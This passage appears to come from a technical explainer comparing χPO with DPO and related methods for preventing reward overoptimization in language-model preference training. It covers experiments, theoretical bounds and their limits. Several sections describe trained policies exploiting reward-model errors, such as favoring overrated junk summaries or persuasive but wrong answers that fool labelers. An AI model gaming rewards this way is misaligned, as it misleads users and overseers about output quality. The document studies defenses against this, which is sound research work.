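To show that DPO can learn much more slowly, they add a second prompt where the safe response is worth log 2/(2·log n) and everything else is worth 0. A large β now wastes this small difference in quality, while a small β still makes DPO fall for the worthless response to the first prompt. Averaged over the two prompts, the best shortfalls at n = 100 are 0.057 for DPO and 0.024 for χPO. At n = 10,000 they are 0.013 and 0.0013. (These four figures are calculations for this text, not results from the paper.)

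These numbers are for the case where training picks the wrong candidate. If it picked the right one, DPO with a very small β would always give the excellent response and earn 1. If a coin flip decided, DPO would average ½, the same as the safe policy. So in this example, χPO protects against a bad outcome without necessarily raising the average. With real reward models, training probably picks the wrong candidate more often than the right one, because a strange response with a very high score is much more likely to be junk than excellent.

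### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO and DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The reference model was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained to write summaries. They trained it with each method on about 93,000 comparisons, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained models' summaries beat the dataset's own on 512 posts. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The uncertainties are standard errors over three random seeds.

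| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO had the higher average in every row. In the first row, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO, the difference is 0.7 points with a standard error of about 2.5, so it could easily be chance. It grows to about 6 points after two epochs and 10 after four. At β = 0.005, DPO collapses while χPO stays above 50%.

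χPO is not immune to long training, though. At β = 0.05, it lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs, and its final win rate was below 50%.

Huang and colleagues also measured the win rate every 250 steps over two epochs of training. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, with a lot of variation between seeds, and then declined. χPO's improved smoothly and leveled off during the second epoch. At the same β, χPO's policy also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence.

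A given β restrains χPO more than DPO, so each row of the table compares a stronger penalty with a weaker one. DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 shows that this value is far too small for DPO, but a developer using DPO would choose a larger one. DPO did much better at 0.05 than at 0.005, and the table includes nothing above 0.05, so its best value may be higher. The table also reports only the final model from each run, although DPO's curve peaked earlier. Tuning β and stopping early might have raised DPO's best result above 55.8%.

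χPO also got more tuning. Its density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced w + log w with

w^a + γ·log w.

The researchers tried a = ¼ and a = 1, and γ = 0.1 and γ = 1, for χPO and picked a combination for each setting. DPO had no corresponding parameters, so χPO's steady results across values of β came partly from tuning a and γ. The paper says that χPO is robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by only a factor of ten.

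With a = ¼, the penalty is much weaker than χ². For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, w + log w is about 1,007, while w^¼ + log w is about 12.5 and DPO's log w is about 6.9. The appendix lists the exponents as 1.25 and 2, apparently after adding 1 to a. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs used the full χ² penalty, and the best χPO result, 56.5%, came from the weaker one. Huang and colleagues say the weaker penalties have similar guarantees with slower rates, but they don't write out the proof.

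Even the weaker version of χPO can prevent extreme changes. At β = 0.005, DPO has to make a response e²⁰⁰ times as likely to represent a one-point gain in reward. The χPO version used at that setting (a = ¼ and γ = 0.1) needs a factor of about 1.6 billion, which is still enormous but about 78 orders of magnitude smaller.

The experiment is good evidence that adding a power of w to DPO's logarithm makes training less sensitive to a small β and extra epochs. It's weak evidence for χ² in particular, because only one of the six rows used it in full. It doesn't show that χPO produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO run. Testing that would require tuning both methods equally and comparing their best models, ideally at the same KL divergence.

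### Other comparisons

In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, described above, the χ² penalty was also easier to tune than the KL penalty, but the best results were similar. The experiment used a separate reward model, so it is evidence about the χ² penalty but not about χPO's loss.

*SquareχPO* (2025) develops a more robust version of χPO that protects the privacy of the people who provided the preference data. It builds mainly on χPO rather than DPO because of χPO's stronger performance. This shows that other researchers find the theory useful, but it isn't a new test of which method trains better language models.

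*f-PO* (2024) trains the model toward an optimal policy and lets the user choose the divergence that measures the remaining distance. χPO instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which changes the optimal policy itself. Each divergence in *f-PO* is zero only when the model matches the optimal policy, so every choice would lead to the same policy with an ideal optimizer and a flexible enough network, but the choice matters when training falls short of that policy.

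*f-PO* reports state-of-the-art benchmark results for one variant, α-PO. This suggests the choice of divergence can affect real models. But it is weak evidence on whether a χ² penalty prevents overoptimization, because *f-PO* doesn't use the divergence as a penalty.

The simplified loss that *f-PO* uses for pairs of responses also complicates the comparison. According to *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), it doesn't generally preserve the original optimum. Two divergences could then give different results because they lead to different policies or because one is easier to optimize.

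### Applying the χ² penalty without training

A developer can also use the χ² penalty to choose among a model's responses, without changing the model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as an alternative to best-of-n sampling.

Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference model's responses to a prompt. Apart from constants, Huang, Block and colleagues bound best-of-n's shortfall relative to a comparator with coverage coefficient C* by

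Rmax·C*·log(Rmax/ε)/n + ε·√n.

The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The second grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely. Best-of-n's coverage coefficient is therefore at most n, and by Cauchy–Schwarz its average error is at most ε·√n. Huang, Block and colleagues construct problems where the loss grows at about this rate.

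Choosing n to balance the two terms gives best-of-n a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible guarantee is of order √C*·ε. If the reward model's error fell by a factor of 1,000, best-of-n's guarantee would improve by a factor of about 100 and the best possible one by a factor of 1,000. Best-of-n can't match the best possible guarantee because n controls both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model.

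Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It has a number of samples n and a penalty coefficient β, and it works as follows:

1. Draw n responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the number λ for which the average of max(0, (U − λ)/β) over those responses is 1. This expression estimates the density ratio that a χ² penalty would give each response.
3. Draw responses again and accept each with a probability proportional to its estimated ratio. A response with the maximum possible score is always accepted.
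4. Return the first accepted response, or one more ordinary sample if none of the n is accepted.

The method behaves very differently from best-of-n on the earlier example, which has an adequate summary A, a good summary B and an overrated junk summary C. Suppose β is 0.3 and the maximum score is 5. This β is equivalent to the earlier coefficient of 0.15 because this paper also uses half of χ². With enough samples, the estimated ratios match those calculated earlier, so the method always rejects A, accepts B a quarter of the time and always accepts C. But C is so rare in the reference model that it makes up only 1.3% of the output, and the average true reward is again 1.97 out of 2.

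Best-of-15 does about as well here. But with n = 1,000, best-of-n returns the junk summary 63% of the time, and its true reward falls to 0.74. InferenceTimePessimism would stay near 1.97 no matter how many samples it drew.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that once n is larger than roughly Rmax/β, up to a logarithmic factor, the shortfall is at most a constant times

ε·√C* + β·C* + ε²/β.

These are the same three terms as in χPO's guarantee, with the reward model's error ε in place of the statistical error s. Setting β = ε/√C* makes the bound match the best possible one, apart from constants. Drawing more samples never weakens the guarantee. True reward can still decline as n grows if it starts above the bound, but it can't fall below the bound.

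The χ² penalty also makes the sampling practical. With Rmax = 1 and β = 0.1, the largest density ratio is around 10, so the method needs tens of samples. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the largest ratio can be close to e¹⁰, and the same procedure could need about 22,000 samples.

### Results as the number of samples grows

Huang, Block and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and resampled from these to simulate different values of n. The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, more than the model in the χPO experiment.

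On GSM8K with the OpenAssistant reward model, the weakest of four, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while its proxy reward stayed high. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose and then leveled off, and its proxy reward stopped increasing.

The next table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy, with a budget of 8,192 samples. ArmoRM, the largest of the reward models, is based on Llama 3 8B.

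| Base model | OpenAssistant, pessimism | OpenAssistant, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3 Small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| Llama 3 3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n made every base model worse, but pessimism did not. Pessimism's gains were small because no selection rule can improve results much with a poor reward model. With ArmoRM, best-of-n had the higher average in every comparison. Most of those differences are within the margin of error, but Mistral's is over 10 points, and each average has a standard error of about 1.8. The pessimistic method should behave like best-of-n as β approaches zero, so the values of β tested for Mistral may have been too large.

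Pessimism had a higher average than best-of-n in 28 of the 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model in the paper's tables, a lower one in 15, and they tied in one. Many of the differences are too small to be statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimism, because it uses the best β for each case but fixes n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well.

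They suspect this is because the tasks graded each answer as either right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability over the right answers in proportion to how often the reference model gives them. If the reference model is right a fifth of the time, every right answer becomes five times as likely, so the largest density ratio equals the average one. In that case, best-of-n with a good n is already nearly optimal under their theory. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage when quality varies more finely, as when a grader checks a whole proof instead of its final answer, but they leave that test to future work.

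## What do the chi-squared guarantees leave uncovered?

χPO's theorem deals with errors that come from having too few comparisons. It doesn't protect against labelers who are reliably wrong, or against heavy-tailed errors, which its assumptions rule out. Its bound is very loose for long responses, and no similar guarantee is possible when human preferences don't fit a single ranking. Later work also shows that training with a KL penalty can have comparable guarantees if the reward is pessimistic.

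### Errors that more data can't remove

Kwa and colleagues assume an error X that has a fixed distribution and may have no upper limit. Huang and colleagues instead assume that the true reward is bounded, that the labels follow from it, and that the set of policies, Π, includes the right one, so the error shrinks as more comparisons are collected. The two results are compatible because the errors that make the KL penalty fail in Kwa and colleagues' setting can't occur in Huang and colleagues' setting.

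In χPO's theorem, the "true reward" is whatever reward explains the labelers' choices. If something reliably fools the labelers, χPO trains the model to favor it, and more data makes χPO fit the labelers' error more precisely.

Suppose the reference model gives a persuasive but wrong answer once in 1,000 responses and an honest answer otherwise. The honest answer is worth 0.8. The wrong one is worth 0, but labelers treat it as worth 1, so they prefer it to an honest answer 55% of the time. The table assumes χPO has learned the labelers' reward exactly. In the table, β is 1/√n because the theorem's best β shrinks at that rate.

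| Comparisons (n) | β | Share of wrong answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.798 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.8% | 0.786 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 19.5% | 0.644 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 100% | 0 |

The theorem still holds, because each policy is better than the one above it by the labelers' standard. DPO would do worse at the same β, since at 0.01 it would already give the wrong answer almost every time. But χPO only postpones the failure. A fixed limit on χ² would bound the harm, by Cauchy–Schwarz, but the theorem's rule for choosing β lowers it as data accumulate, which loosens the limit. A developer who suspects systematic errors should stop lowering β at some point, though the theorem doesn't show where.

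In a related objection, Wang and colleagues argue that penalties on distance from a reference model suppress useful improvements and hide the question of what the objective should be.

A limited reward model can also make errors that more comparisons don't reduce. For example, a model that can only add a fixed amount per word will overrate very long answers. The theorem assumes that such errors don't occur.

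### How many comparisons does the theorem need?

The bound includes the factor e^(2Rmax), which is 7.4 when Rmax is 1 and about 22,000 when Rmax is 5. Since the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, the number needed to reach a given error grows with the square of this factor.

Suppose the comparator has a coverage coefficient of 4, B is 2Rmax, and log(|Π|/δ) is 10. Ignoring the theorem's unstated constant, guaranteeing that the shortfall is at most a tenth of Rmax takes about 870,000 comparisons when Rmax is 1 and about 8 trillion when Rmax is 5. At 95% confidence, a log(|Π|/δ) of 10 allows for only about 1,100 candidate policies, and a larger set would require more comparisons. Huang and colleagues' experiment used about 93,000.

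The factor arises because a comparison provides little information when one response is much better than the other. At χPO's clipping limit, which is 10 points when Rmax is 5, the slope of σ is only about 1/22,000, compared with ¼ for two equally good responses. The bound therefore probably overstates the data needed when most pairs are close in quality. Huang and colleagues point out that all earlier work based on the Bradley–Terry model has the same exponential dependence, so it isn't specific to χ².

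Choosing β is also hard in practice, because the best value, s/√C*, depends on quantities a developer doesn't know. Held-out comparisons between the reference model's responses show how well the implied reward predicts choices between them, but not how good the trained policy's responses are. Checking that requires new judgments of the policy's responses, which offline training was supposed to avoid.

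### Long responses

The coverage coefficient can become enormous when a policy makes many small changes. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each an independent choice between two equally likely words, and training raises the probability of one word from 50% to 61.2% every time. The χ² divergence for each token is 0.05. KL divergences of independent choices add up, but their coverage coefficients multiply:

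C = 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000, while KL ≈ 200 × 0.025 = 5 nats.

| Tokens | KL, in nats | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 17,000 |
| 500 | 12.6 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

At 200 tokens, matching this policy could take thousands of times as many comparisons as matching one with a coefficient of 4, even if the only change is a slight preference for plainer words. If the developer doesn't know C* and sets β to s, the bound is weaker by a further factor of about 130 (√17,000).

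Keeping the coefficient C at 20 would allow each word's probability to rise only to about 56% in a 200-token response, and to 53% in a 1,000-token response. But a policy that gives only the best twentieth of the reference model's responses has a C of 20 at any length. So the χ² penalty favors choosing among complete responses over making a small stylistic change throughout.

One could instead add up the χ² divergences of the individual tokens, which here gives 10, or about twice the KL divergence. Using this sum would be less conservative, but it wouldn't limit the χ² divergence of complete responses, so the Cauchy–Schwarz guarantee would no longer follow.

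Large coefficients are also hard to estimate. In the 200-token example, a typical response from the trained model has a density ratio of about 130, but the average is 17,000 because a few responses have far larger ratios. About half of that average comes from responses with ratios above 1.8 million, which make up only about 1 in 700 of the trained model's responses. A batch of 64 responses would usually contain none of them, so the estimate would be much too low.

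On the training data, a typical response from the reference model has a density ratio w of about 0.006, so w is negligible in w + log w and χPO's loss is almost the same as DPO's. The χ² term matters mainly for the roughly 5% of responses with ratios above 1. A response with a very large ratio can dominate an update, because χPO's gradient contains the factor w + 1 where DPO's has 1. This may be why density ratios made Huang and colleagues' training unstable. Their weaker substitute, w^¼, reduces a ratio of 1.8 million to about 37.

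Clipping only partly helps. Once the implied difference for a pair reaches the clipping limit, its gradient is zero, so the pair no longer affects training, even if the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Clipping also doesn't limit the ratios of responses that aren't in the data.

The theorem requires such a limit for every policy in Π. In the example, a response with the favored word in all 200 places has a ratio of about 3 × 10¹⁷, so B would have to be at least 3 × 10¹⁴ when β = 0.001. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that removing from Π the policies that exceed the limit may be hard in practice. To stay within the limit, a model would have to stop favoring those words partway through a response once it had used many of them.

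### Preferences without a single ranking

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each response a score, so it can't represent a group that usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For such cases, Huang and colleagues look for a minimax winner, the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent. Preferences are symmetric, so a minimax winner wins at least half the time against any other policy.

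Their Theorem 7.1 shows that covering a minimax winner isn't enough. They construct two problems that differ only in the labelers' preferences. In each one, some minimax winner makes no response more than twice as likely as the reference model does. Yet for any number of comparisons and any algorithm, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in at least one of the problems. The duality gap is zero for a minimax winner and at most 2.

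For example, suppose the reference model gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and labelers are indifferent between A and B.

| | C's win rate against A | C's win rate against B | Minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 25% | 100% | always A |
| Second case | 100% | 25% | always B |

The data cover the winner well in both cases, but they contain only ties between A and B, so they can't show which case is real. Even the best hedge, which gives each response a third of the time, loses to some opponent 58% of the time. When each response has a single score, it's enough to know how good the comparator is, but here one must also know how it does against opponents that the data don't cover.

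Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of χPO for this setting. It first fits a model of the labelers' preferences. In each round, it uses this model to predict each response's win rate against the current policy, then updates the policy using the mixed χ² and KL penalty plus a penalty for changing too much in one round. The final policy uses one of the rounds' policies, chosen at random.

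The iterative version has a weaker guarantee. It works well if, for every strong opponent, some opponent that is nearly as strong has a χ² divergence of at most C from the reference model. This is a weaker requirement than covering every policy, but a stronger one than covering only the winner. The statistical part of the bound is proportional to C/√n, so ten times as large a C takes a hundred times as many comparisons. (The discussion after the theorem in the preprint says that the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to C, which doesn't follow from the stated bound.)

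### Private and corrupted labels

*SquareχPO* keeps χPO's single-policy guarantee when the labels are private. To protect labelers, the system flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before storing it, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. Because the flipping rate is known, training can correct for it on average. *SquareχPO* does this by replacing the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between predicted probabilities and rescaled labels.

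Privacy multiplies the statistical error by

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, the system flips 27% of labels and c is 2.2, so the same accuracy takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons. At ε = 0.1, it flips 47.5% of labels and needs about 400 times as many. But the error still shrinks like 1/√n, and the only coverage that matters is the data's coverage of the comparator.

Corruption of an unknown kind is worse. *SquareχPO* assumes that each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution. This adds a term proportional to e^(2Rmax)·(B/Rmax)·√C*·√α, which doesn't shrink with n. With Rmax = 1, B = 2 and C* = 4, the multiplier on √α is about 30. Ignoring constants, the added term is then about 3 at α = 1%, three times the whole range of true reward, and it is below 1 only if α is less than about 0.1%.

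The term grows to √(α·c(ε)) if the corruption comes after the privacy step, because correcting for the random flips also magnifies the corruption. At ε = 0.1, it is about 4.5 times as large as when the corruption comes first.

This model of corruption doesn't cover a misleading response that fools nearly every labeler who sees it, because any given label can be corrupt only with probability α.

Differentially private training doesn't require a χ² penalty. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) combines a KL penalty with pessimism for offline training and proves optimal rates for that setting.

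### Is KL really too weak?

Huang and colleagues' claim that KL is too weak holds when one combines a KL penalty with an ordinary learned reward. It doesn't hold when the reward is pessimistic enough. Let Û be a reward estimate that is never higher than the true reward V, and let π̂ be the best policy for Û under a KL penalty. For any comparator π*,

E_π̂[V] ≥ E_π̂[Û] ≥ E_π*[Û] − β·KL(π*‖π0).

The first step holds because Û never overrates a response, and the second because π̂ does at least as well as π* on the penalized objective. The shortfall is therefore at most

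E_π*[V − Û] + β·KL(π*‖π0).

Both terms depend only on the comparator, so this is a single-policy guarantee. It also holds without the KL penalty (β = 0), so the protection comes from the pessimistic reward.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, review a version of this argument and then improve on it for a different target. They construct Û by fitting a reward and subtracting a margin for uncertainty. The margin is larger for responses that reward models could score differently even if their scores agree on the data.

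In the earlier example with four responses and 100 comparisons, the two candidate rewards agree about the safe response and the filler, so these get no margin. They disagree about the two rare responses, which get a margin of at least 1. The worthless rare response therefore scores 0 or less instead of 1. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy now gives the safe response more than 99.99% of the time. Its shortfall is about 0.00002, compared with 0.498 for DPO and 0.026 for χPO at the same β. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

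Combining a KL penalty with a pessimistic reward could be especially advantageous for long responses. With β = 0.01, the KL penalty on the 200-token comparator is 0.05, while a penalty using half of χ² instead would be about 86. The pessimistic reward's margin can also be small for such a comparator, because it depends on how well the reward model generalizes.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues give an example with three responses, where one has feature A, another has feature B, and a rare third has both. A response's reward is the sum of its features' values, so data on the two common responses also determine the reward of the rare one. The optimal policy's largest density ratio can be arbitrarily large, but their measure of uncertainty stays below 12. Huang and colleagues say their own techniques do not seem to extend to coverage measures of this kind.

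The margin is hard to calculate for a large language model. Zhao, Ji and colleagues refer to heuristics for neural networks, but if a heuristic misses a flaw, Û may overrate some response and the guarantee no longer holds. χPO doesn't need a separate uncertainty estimate for each response.

### A different target

The sharper results for KL use a different measure of success from Huang and colleagues' results, which compare policies on true reward alone. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares the trained policy with the best policy for E[V] − β·KL and counts the KL penalty as part of the outcome.

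The number of samples needed to get within ε of the penalized objective's optimum grows like 1/ε rather than 1/ε². This is because the objective curves downward near its maximum, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. The squared error is an average over an unknown policy between the trained and optimal ones, so Zhao, Ye and colleagues need the reference model to cover all policies.

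Zhao, Ji and colleagues remove this requirement with a pessimistic reward. The unknown policy then gives less probability than the optimal policy to the responses that Û underrates most. The average squared error under the unknown policy is therefore no larger than under the optimal policy, so only the optimal policy needs good coverage.

For χ² and other penalties based on strongly convex functions, they need neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. The reason is easiest to see with a penalty of β/2 times χ², when no density ratio reaches zero. The loss on the penalized objective is then exactly

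Var0(X)/(2β),

which depends only on errors over the reference model's responses.

Coverage still matters for true reward under a χ² penalty. Comparing the trained policy with a comparator on true reward alone requires adding back the comparator's penalty, (β/2)·(C* − 1). The best β then gives a bound of √(Var0(X)·(C* − 1)), which depends on the comparator's coverage in much the same way as the bound in χPO's theorem.

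The faster rate for KL also disappears when the target is true reward. Suppose the comparator is 5 nats from the reference model and we allow the penalty to lower true reward by at most 0.01. Then β must be 0.002. If ε = 0.01, the faster rate's 1/(βε) is 50,000, while the ordinary 1/ε² is 10,000.

Even for the penalized target, KL depends on coverage in a way that χ² doesn't. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that for KL, some problems require samples in proportion to the optimal policy's largest density ratio, whatever the algorithm. In their construction, with rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio can reach e^(1/(4β)), about 150 at β = 0.05 and 270,000 at β = 0.02. Consistent with the theory, in their simulations and a test on handwritten digits, changing the reference policy's coverage affected the results under KL but made little difference under χ² once there were enough data. These experiments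 also measured the penalized objectives, so they don't show which penalty gives higher true reward.

Later papers obtain fast rates for KL without pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) relies on the KL penalty keeping the optimal policy's density ratios below a fixed limit, though that limit is very large when β is small. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), methods without pessimism have needed either coverage of all policies or a sample size that can grow exponentially with 1/β, while with pessimism the growth is only polynomial.

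*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the fast rate to multi-step decisions, again without pessimism. Its first bound grows exponentially with both the number of steps and the inverse of the penalty coefficient, and a second result removes this explicit dependence. These results show that a strong KL penalty can make learning efficient. They don't contradict Huang and colleagues' examples of DPO failing with a weak penalty and an ordinary learned reward.
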